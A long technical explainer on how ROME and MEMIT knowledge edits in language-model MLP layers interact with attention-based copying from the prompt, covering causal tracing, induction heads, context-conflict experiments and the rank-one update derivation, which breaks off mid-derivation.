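# How edited MLP associations interact with attention to context in language models

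## How a transformer recalls a stored fact and copies one from the prompt

Knowledge editing means changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Two well-known editing methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and its successor MEMIT, which handles many facts at once, change weights in layers called MLPs so that the model answers a question differently. Attention heads also help produce the answer. They carry information from one word to another, and some copy answers directly from the prompt. An edited model can therefore take its answer from the altered weights or from the prompt, and the two may conflict.

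Suppose someone edits a model to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. If the edit succeeds, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" when no other text comes before it. The prompt can also start with a sentence that gives a location, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" or "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid". Paris is the original answer, which the model gave before the edit, Rome is the edited answer, and the context answer is whichever city the added sentence names.

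In the Paris version, the context answer and the original answer are the same. If the model answers Paris, we cannot tell from the output alone whether it copied the word or recalled an old association that the edit failed to remove. In the Madrid version, the two answers differ. Answering Madrid suggests copying, and answering Rome means the edit held. Paris must have come from the weights, because it appears nowhere in that prompt.

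### Tokens, the residual stream and MLP layers

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies from model to model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For simplicity, we treat "Tower" in the running example as the last subject token, meaning the final token of the subject's name, and "in" as the final token of the prompt.

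Each token starts out as a long vector of numbers, and that vector passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to it, the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $\ell$ is the layer, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, in which whatever one component adds stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

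Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at "in" can contain information from "Tower", but not vice versa. A sentence placed before the question can therefore affect every token of the question, including "Tower".

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, so it moves no information between tokens. Its first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a longer vector $k$, and its second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into the output $v = Wk$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats $W$ as a memory that stores the value $v$ under the key $k$. Any matrix can be used this way. Given a set of keys and their values, least squares finds the $W$ that brings the outputs $Wk_j$ as close as possible to the values $v_j$. Because the operation is linear, a small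 shift in the key also shifts the retrieved value, so a value can be partly retrieved.

On this view, the Eiffel Tower's key retrieves a vector that encodes properties of the Eiffel Tower, and an edit changes $W$ so that the same key retrieves something that leads to Rome. (Attention also has "keys" and "values". They are unrelated to these, as Meng and colleagues warn in a footnote.)

### Where a head looks and what it writes

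Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between tokens. Each attention block consists of many heads running in parallel; GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has 1,200 in total. A head working at position $i$ multiplies the vector there by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by a second matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key gives $j$ a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. A value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$ then determine what the head adds to the residual stream at $i$:

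$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that this formula has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much the head takes from each source token. The value and output matrices determine what information the head writes from that token, and the destination token affects only the weights, not this information.

This separation has visible effects in small models. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to an earlier "keep" and raise the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head must also raise the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it writes depends only on "keep".

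An edit at "Tower" changes the vector from which later attention heads compute both their key and their value at that position. The edit could therefore change how much those heads attend to "Tower", or change only the information they copy from it. A sentence about Madrid could also draw attention away from "Tower", because a head's attention weights sum to one, so more weight on "Madrid" leaves less for other tokens.

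### Three ways of looking inside

The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the network, passes it through the model's final output layer and reads off the highest-scoring words. In Lincroft and colleagues' demonstration on an Eiffel Tower prompt, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the vector at "Tower" in layer 20. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such readings are correlational, because the model may never use the information that can be recovered from a vector.

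Ablation removes a component's output, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the effect on the answer. A large effect shows that the answer depended on that component, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it didn't, because models can often produce the same result in several ways. Attention knockout is a narrower version that stops one position from attending to another over a range of layers.

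Activation patching replaces a vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from a run on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" and put it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The answer changed from Rome to Paris, so this one vector carried enough information to determine the city.

### Recall in three steps

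The standard account of how models retrieve a fact comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). They studied two unedited models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They tested each on about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly, such as completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

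Recall begins at the last subject token, where early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to list the 50 top-scoring words at that position and counted how many came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. Ablating a run of early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, whereas ablating attention at the same token cut it by less than 30%.

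Meanwhile the relation, the "is owned by" or "is in" part of the prompt, reaches the final token. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the correct answer fell by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked at earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject, so the relation reaches the final token before the information about the subject does.

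Then heads in the middle and upper layers attend from the final token to the subject and extract the attribute that answers the question. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top word in the attention output at the final token, in at least one layer, for 68.2% of questions, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The heads also transform the information they extract, raising the correct word from an average rank of about 1,000th in the enriched subject vector to first in the attention output.

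Attention heads seem to store some associations themselves, as well as moving information stored in MLPs. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own value and output weights already linked the subject to the answer. An edit that changes only MLP weights leaves such a link in place.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still call this outline canonical, but note that later work finds several mechanisms whose effects add up. Some of the disagreement concerns the last step. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, worked mainly on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "The capital of France is". They found heads that carry "France" itself to the final token, after which a late MLP shifts the vector towards "Paris".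 But one of those heads could also turn countries into capitals through its own value and output weights, so heads and MLPs don't have fully separate roles even in a model of 117 million parameters.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes other heads, called relation heads, that attend to the relation and raise the scores of a whole class of plausible answers, whatever the subject is. In the running example, such a head would raise Paris, Rome and Madrid together in response to "is in". Storage also appears diffuse. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced the smallest set of layers that a subject's vector must pass through for recall to succeed. These sets were often sparse, with gaps, and no one layer or block of layers held a given fact.

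The refinement most relevant to edits is that text before the subject can change the subject's vector. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave four unedited open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year decides the answer. They patched the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's club, lowered that of the second year's club, and barely changed the scores of the player's other clubs. The year had therefore altered the subject's vector before any late head read it. The year also affected the answer by a second route, in which the final token attends to the year directly and upper MLP layers turn the resulting information into a preference for one club.

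A date is milder than a contradiction, and Niwa and colleagues did not test false statements. But their result shows that the vector at "Tower", the token where ROME and MEMIT make their change, depends partly on the text before it. An edit therefore cannot set that vector permanently.

### Copying from the prompt

A transformer can copy a token from the prompt without using a stored fact. In the simplest case, a head attends to an earlier token, and its value and output matrices raise that token's score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that, by their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model with attention but no MLPs were mainly copying. Heads of this simple type are limited because they select tokens by general plausibility, regardless of how the earlier text used them.

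Given a sequence A B C A B, induction heads predict C, because C followed B earlier. This takes two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head in the lower layer writes at each position a trace of the token just before it, so the vector at C contains a trace of B. At the second B, the induction head in the higher layer forms a query for positions that follow a B, which matches the key at C. Its value and output matrices then raise the score of C. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer could not do this, because the vectors at C and at the second B initially have no information in common.

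In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The Eiffel Tower is in", the previous-token head copies information about the first "in" to the position of "Madrid". At the final "in", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Madrid" and raises its score as the next token. This procedure doesn't depend on stored facts about the tower. Elhage and colleagues showed this by giving their two-layer model random tokens repeated in the same order. Its induction heads still found the right continuations.

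That clear demonstration comes from a toy model. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads that work on the same principle, and that some match on more than just the preceding token. Barez and colleagues add that the mechanism is more complex in models with MLPs and many layers. The running example is also easy because its context repeats the question word for word.

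### Both routes end in attention

The stored answer in an edited model has to get from "Tower" to the final token, and only attention can move it there. Meng and colleagues assumed this when they proposed ROME. They hypothesized that middle MLP layers build up the recalled information and attention at higher layers copies it to the last token. Describing the competition between the edit and the prompt as MLP against attention is therefore inaccurate, though it does little harm as shorthand.

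Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, compared the two routes in unedited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their prompts stated a false capital ("The capital of France is Rome") and then asked for the capital. The models sometimes answered from memory and sometimes from the prompt. In both cases, early MLP layers mattered for enriching the tokens, and late attention mattered for bringing the answer to the final token, where attention outputs matched the eventual answer far more often than MLP outputs did. Jin and colleagues trace the conflict between the two answers to the late layers, where the outputs of heads that favour the stored answer merge with those of heads that favour the context answer.

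An attention head recalls a stored fact by reading a subject token whose vector MLPs have enriched, and copies one from the prompt by reading the answer's own token. Both tokens can appear in the same sentence, as when a prompt states a false capital for France. In cases where GPT-2 XL still answered from memory, blocking its final token from attending to the false capital raised the probability of the true one, but blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence lowered it. The sentence supplied both a rival answer and a second mention of France from which the model could recall Paris.

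Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL a true and a false sentence together. The model gave the answer that agreed with its memory 97.6% of the time, but the final token now copied the capital from the true sentence instead of extracting it from the subject. If an edited model behaves the same way, the prompt that says "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could restore the answer "Paris" by copying alone, even if no trace of the original association survives in the weights.

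## What causal tracing measures, and what it misses when the prompt contains an answer

Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing to choose where ROME would edit a model. Their prompts contained no answer to copy, so the experiment measured only recall. Later researchers had to change the experiment to use it on prompts that do contain an answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The Eiffel Tower is in".

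### Three runs of the same prompt

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter hides the subject and then looks for internal states that bring the answer back. This takes three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves every internal vector. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about, so the probability of "Paris" falls. The restored run keeps the noise but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers compute normally.

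Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the original answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o]$ its probability when the experimenter restores the vector $h_i^{\ell}$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$. The total effect is what the noise destroyed, and the indirect effect is how much of that loss one restored state recovers:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

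$$\text{IE}(h_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that unedited GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. As expected, restoring late-layer vectors at the final token recovered much of this probability. The new finding was that restoring middle-layer vectors at the last subject token also recovered some of it. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average.

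Meng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention block did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring a run of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points. So attention at the end of the prompt recovered slightly more of the answer's probability than MLPs at the subject did, even in the experiment used to argue for editing MLPs.

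Another test supported a special role for the MLPs. A clean vector restored in a low layer at "Tower" still has to pass through the MLPs above it. Meng and colleagues froze those MLPs' outputs at their values from the corrupted run, then restored the clean vector. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs, so the MLPs in between must have been turning a clean name into information about the thing named. Freezing attention at the same token produced no comparable difference.

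Causal tracing results for GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX were similar to those for GPT-2 XL, except that attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more in both models. Some individual facts were also exceptions. For a prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### From a restored answer to a layer to edit

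Restoring mid-layer MLP outputs at the last subject token recovers the answer. The argument for ROME was that the model therefore recalls the fact there, so an editor should change the weights there. Meng and colleagues tried this, and the edits worked, which seemed to confirm the argument.

The recovery holds on average, but individual facts vary widely. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT can change facts in that model by editing layers 4 to 9, yet many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The wording of the prompt can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reports that tracing put the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find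 the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are too few to generalize from, but they show that a single trace does not establish a fixed location for a fact.

Recovery is also weak evidence of recall because restoring a state shows that it is enough to bring back the answer in a damaged run, not that the intact model needs it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that these two properties can differ greatly. They measured each layer's importance at the final token in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts and an unedited 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is the amount a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that score when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with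 one from another prompt and lets all later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the removal also deprives later layers of their usual input. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, and the attention block in layer 20 then added far more to the answer than it had before. Late MLPs, which tended to lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

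Self-repair is one reason a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component didn't matter. But McGrath and colleagues removed outputs at the final token, so they didn't measure how well a model compensates for losing the MLP outputs at "Tower".

Causal tracing has been least reliable as a guide to where to edit a fact. Hase and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J at nine layers, one at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the fact's tracing effect at that layer. If facts are best edited where the model stores them, edits should be more successful when the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

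In that last comparison, ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the final one, which left tracing very little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they set other goals besides inserting a new answer, such as erasing or strengthening a known fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left 41.5% unexplained. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task that copied tracing's set-up, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer even though noise hid the subject.

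Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing locates information as it passes through the network on a given run, while editing depends on where a change of weights will alter the output. A strong enough change at one layer may override what five or ten other layers contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact.

Work on other architectures suggests that the match between tracing and editing varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. It was lower in Dream because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified. These figures compare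 layer averages, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the LLaDA result doesn't contradict theirs.

Tracing did identify a good token to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. But an edit can succeed without tracing. *Precise Localization of Memories* introduces a method that scores single MLP neurons by how much they add to the answer at the end of the prompt, and changes only the top-scoring ones. In GPT-J, its edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, against 99.2% for ROME. It also did less damage to other facts about the same subject. On a test made up mostly of such facts, it kept 84.2% of the model's answers, against 37.4% for ROME. The paper attributes ROME's greater damage to tracing, which corrupts only the subject and so ignores the relation. That may be right, but the two methods also write their changes differently,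 so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of location.

### Why noise on the subject cannot reveal copying

The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" contains no answer for attention heads to copy. Causal tracing on this prompt would therefore give a copying head an effect near zero, even if that head determined every answer when a context was present. This limitation comes from the prompt, not from the formulas.

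When a context sentence contains the answer, adding noise only to the question's subject doesn't let causal tracing isolate recall from copying. For example, an edited model might be given "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. The Eiffel Tower is in" and answer "Madrid". An induction head that matches the two occurrences of "in" can copy the answer without using the second "Tower". Noise there might barely change the probability of "Madrid", so the total effect would be tiny and restoring a state would have almost no loss to reverse. Alternatively, the model might use the subject's name to find the relevant sentence in the prompt. Noise would then lower the probability of "Madrid", and restoring the vector at "Tower" would raise it again. This would look like recall on a tracing plot, even though the restoration had only recovered the model's ability to look up the answer in the prompt.

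Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, applied causal tracing to prompts that contain an answer. They built Fakepedia, a set of 6,090 paragraphs written by GPT-3.5, each of which elaborates a false fact, such as Nintendo having developed Apple's iOS 8. GPT-2 XL could recall the true version of each fact. They ran their traces on unedited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B and sorted the prompts by which answer the model gave. GPT-2 XL gave the context answer 36.8% of the time and Llama-2 58.9%. In a harder version, the paragraph gave the false fact about a different subject and a final sentence linked the two subjects. Both models then gave the context answer only about 5% of the time, although it was still in the prompt to copy.

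Monea and colleagues changed the original tracing method in two ways. They had found that results depended heavily on the type and amount of noise, so they replaced the subject's tokens with a special non-text token instead of adding noise. They also restored all layers at one token together, then divided the recovered probability by the total effect to make prompts comparable even when they lost different amounts of probability.

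The MLPs at the last subject token had a large effect when the models ignored the context, but no component stood out when the models gave the context answer. A classifier trained on 18 tracing measurements told the two kinds of answer apart in GPT-2 XL with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for one that had only the answer's probabilities in the clean and corrupted runs. The effect of the MLPs at the last subject token was the first classifier's most useful input.

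Monea and colleagues take this to mean that answering from context is a distributed process. Their design can't establish that, because it damages the subject but leaves the context answer intact, so it could miss a few heads that copied "Nintendo" straight from the paragraph. Their "ungrounded" group also contains every answer other than the one in the context, including wrong guesses that the model neither copied nor correctly recalled. They have stronger evidence for their MLP result, which is that answers that go against the context tend to depend on the same site that Meng and colleagues found.

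### Comparing prompts with and without a context

Another approach is to trace or ablate the same question twice, once alone and once after a passage that contains the answer. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) did this in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, using unedited Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model. They were studying retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt. GPT-4 wrote the passages, and each named the correct answer exactly once.

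For Llama-2, the indirect effect of MLPs at the last subject token fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one, on 50 examples. This drop may not show that context turns off recall, because the two conditions differ in more than the passage. Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but corrupted the whole passage as well when there was one, so far more of the input was still corrupted when they restored the MLP state. Their prompt also told the model to use the context and not its prior knowledge.

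Attention knockout gives a fairer comparison. Without a passage, stopping the final token from attending to the subject lowered the answer's probability by 95% in Llama-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2. With a passage, the same knockout lowered it by less than 5% in both. Yet stopping the final token from attending to the answer's own token in the passage lowered it by only about 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. If the models had relied on direct copying alone, this second knockout should have lowered it much more. The passage stated the true answer, so either recall or copying could have supplied it, and a model that loses one may fall back on the other. The small effect of blocking attention to the subject therefore shows that the models could answer these prompts without recall, but not that recall had stopped.

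*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short follow-up by much of the same team, reports about a tenfold drop in the tracing effect for Llama-2 and a 35-fold drop for Phi-2. It also reports losses of 20% and 25% from blocking the subject without any passage, compared with 95% and 60% in the earlier paper. The change is in the same direction in both papers, but its size remains uncertain.

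### Swapping the context answer

An experimenter who wants to measure copying can change the thing that the model would copy. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, did so with ATLAS, a question-answering model trained to use retrieved text. They chose about 1,250 questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a context sentence. Then they replaced the true answer in that sentence with a false one of the same type, for example Tehran with Rome, and tracked which of the two the model favoured:

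$$Y = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{context})}{P(o \mid \text{context})}$$

Here $c$ is the false context answer and $o$ the true one. The total effect is the change in $Y$ when the false sentence is swapped in for the true one. The indirect effect is the change in $Y$ when an internal state from the run with the false sentence is inserted into the run with the true sentence. A state that carries the copied answer should shift $Y$ towards $c$. On most questions the swap moved ATLAS strongly towards the false answer, and almost all of the indirect effect came from the answer's tokens in the context. States at the context's subject and relation words had effects close to zero.

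In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the false answer in place and added noise to either the subject or the relation in the context sentence. Both kinds of noise made ATLAS less likely to copy the answer, by similar amounts. They infer that the model first checks whether a sentence is relevant and, if it is, copies from it. This check can be crude. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Stockholm" after "Milan has been the capital since 1634", which doesn't mention Sweden. After "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which doesn't mention a capital, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98.

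When Farahani and Johansson severed MLPs from the restored path in ATLAS, copying suffered badly, especially in the middle layers. Severing attention had less effect. This suggests that MLPs can take part in copying too, though the result may not carry over to the models that people usually edit. ATLAS has an encoder that processes the question and context, and a separate decoder that writes the answer. Farahani and Johansson suspect that the MLPs translate copied words from the encoder to the decoder, a step that GPT-style models don't have.

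### Patching the subject and blocking its view of the context

Swapping the answer shows what the model copies, but not whether the context also interferes with recall before the late heads combine recalled and copied information. One could test this by taking the vector at "Tower" from the bare question and inserting it at the second "Tower" in the prompt about Madrid. If an edited model then switched from "Madrid" to "Rome", the context must have been weakening the edited association at the subject. If it still answered "Madrid", the copying route was probably strong enough to override an intact edit.

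Patching between different prompts introduces unintended differences, such as a change in the subject's position. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes a related problem for models that learned conflicting versions of a fact in training. A source prompt about someone unfamiliar may not trigger recall, and one that is too similar may carry the same conflict. The paper's solution is to run the same prompt through two models, only one of which has the conflict, and patch between them. Editing makes such pairs easy to obtain, because the edited and unedited models differ only in the edited weights.

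A more direct method is to keep the context in the prompt but block the subject's tokens from attending to it. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, did this in unedited vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Their prompts stated a false fact about a celebrity, building or artwork, then gave the subject as a name or a picture, and then asked the question. They blocked attention to the false statement at the first layer, then extended the block to higher layers. Every other path stayed open, so the final token could still attend to the false answer and copy it.

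With named subjects, blocking attention from the subject's tokens to the false statement moved the models sharply towards the stored answer. Paraselli and colleagues then repeated the block while holding the MLP outputs at the subject to their values from the unblocked run, and most of the shift disappeared. The context had therefore been acting largely through those MLPs, and their outputs favoured the stored answer less when the subject's tokens could attend to the false statement.

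Pictures served as a comparison because a model needs more layers to identify a building from a photograph than from its name. By then, on this account, it is too late for the context to suppress recall. Blocking attention to the context made little difference for pictures, and the models' answers fit the same pattern. When asked for a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored answer 2.2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83.0% of the time if it showed a photograph. The gap was much smaller for some other questions and models.

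Paraselli and colleagues describe the effect as suppression of recall. But their main measure, the log-probability of the stored answer minus that of the context answer, would also fall if the MLPs began to write information favouring the context answer. In either case, context changes what the MLPs contribute at the token where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. Tracing on questions without context cannot show this change.

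### Three ways for a pathway to win

These experiments use different measures of which pathway has the most influence, and their results are easy to confuse. One measure is whether the model outputs a pathway's answer. Another is how much each pathway adds to an answer's score, which is the direct effect that McGrath and colleagues measured. A third is whether removing a pathway changes the model's answer.

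The measures can disagree on a single prompt. In an invented example, the heads reading "Tower" in an edited model add 6 points to the score of "Rome", and the heads reading "Madrid" add 4 points to "Madrid". The model answers "Rome", and the heads reading "Tower" made the largest contribution. If an experimenter ablates those heads and later layers make up 70% of the loss, as in the Chinchilla model, "Rome" keeps 4.2 points and still beats "Madrid". An experimenter who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the heads reading "Tower" didn't matter.

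Removing an attention head can also have different effects in different contexts. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), half of the heads that most favoured the context answer under one kind of conflict had the opposite effect under another.

A component's direct effect can also understate its importance to an edit. An MLP at "Tower" has a direct effect of exactly zero on the answer, because its output reaches the final token only through attention. Yet undoing a successful edit to that MLP would turn "Rome" back into "Paris". An experimenter who ranked components by what they add at the final token would credit the attention heads with the whole answer and miss the edit.

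## What a ROME or MEMIT edit writes into the MLP weights

ROME changes only the second matrix $W$ of one middle-layer MLP and leaves every attention head unchanged. Meng and colleagues chose to act at the last subject token because of their causal tracing results. A calculation short enough to do by hand gives both the change to $W$ and the share of the edit that remains when text before the subject alters the MLP's input.

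### The key: an average over random openings

In the edited layer, the MLP's first matrix and nonlinearity turn the vector at "Tower" into a key $k$. That vector depends partly on the text before the subject, so "Tower" has a slightly different key in every prompt. ROME uses an average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + \text{subject})$$

Each $x_j$ is an opening of 2 to 10 tokens that the model generated at random, and ROME uses 50 of them. Averaging keeps what the keys have in common, mostly the subject, and reduces the effect of any one opening. Because the openings are random, the average doesn't account for a sentence that disputes the fact.

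Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, tested whether averaging the key helps by making each of 5,000 separate edits twice, once with the averaged key and once with the key from the bare prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the edited answer became more probable than the original on 95.8% of paraphrases with the averaged key and on 88.7% with the bare-prompt key. In the larger GPT-J, the figures were 99.1% and 97.0%.

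### The value: a vector that makes the rest of the model answer "Rome"

ROME next needs an output for the MLP to give in response to that key. It replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with a free vector $z$, keeps all the weights fixed, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big)$$

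The first term is small when the model gives the edited answer $o^*$ after the prompt $p$, here "The Eiffel Tower is in", with each random opening in front. The second term compares the model's predictions with and without $z$ after the prompt $p'$, "The Eiffel Tower is a", and penalizes any difference, so that the Eiffel Tower remains a tower. The vector that minimizes the sum is $v_*$. (A later method, CoRE, changes this objective to make edits hold up better when text precedes the question.)

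The optimization backpropagates through all the layers above the edit, including the attention heads that attend to "Tower". So $v_*$ is whatever vector makes those layers predict "Rome" after those prompts. It need not resemble how the model itself stores a location.

ROME's optimization strongly favors the new answer. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their benchmark of 21,919 false facts to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the edited answer's probability averaged 97.9 percentage points above the original answer's on the prompts used for the edits, and 62.7 points above it on paraphrases. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, found that ROME's new value vectors in Llama-2 7B were much longer than the ones they replaced.

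### Fitting the pair into the matrix

The last step is to find a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Meng and colleagues assume that the original $W$ is already the least-squares fit to the keys $K$ and values $V$ that the layer learned in training. A least-squares fit satisfies

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

The new matrix should fit the old pairs as well as it can while meeting the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly. A vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ handles the constraint. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(W'k_* - v_*)$ to zero gives

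$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Write $C$ for $KK^\top$ and subtract the first equation from the second. Most terms cancel, leaving $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The keys that a layer learned in training are unknown, so ROME estimates $C$ from the keys that occur when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia text. The overall scale of $C$ has no effect on the edit, because $C^{-1}$ appears once in the update and once in the denominator of $\Lambda$, where the scale cancels.

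The matrix $C$ records which directions keys commonly point in, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives those directions less weight. The edit therefore responds most to the features of the Eiffel Tower's key that are rare in other keys. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves an equivalent description. If keys follow a normal distribution with covariance $C$, ROME's edit adds the least variance to the layer's output on other inputs of any rank-one change that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

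### Key overlap: what remains when the key shifts

Suppose that a different text comes before the subject, so the edited layer receives a key $k$ instead of $k_*$. Multiplying it by the new matrix gives

$$W'k = Wk + s\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

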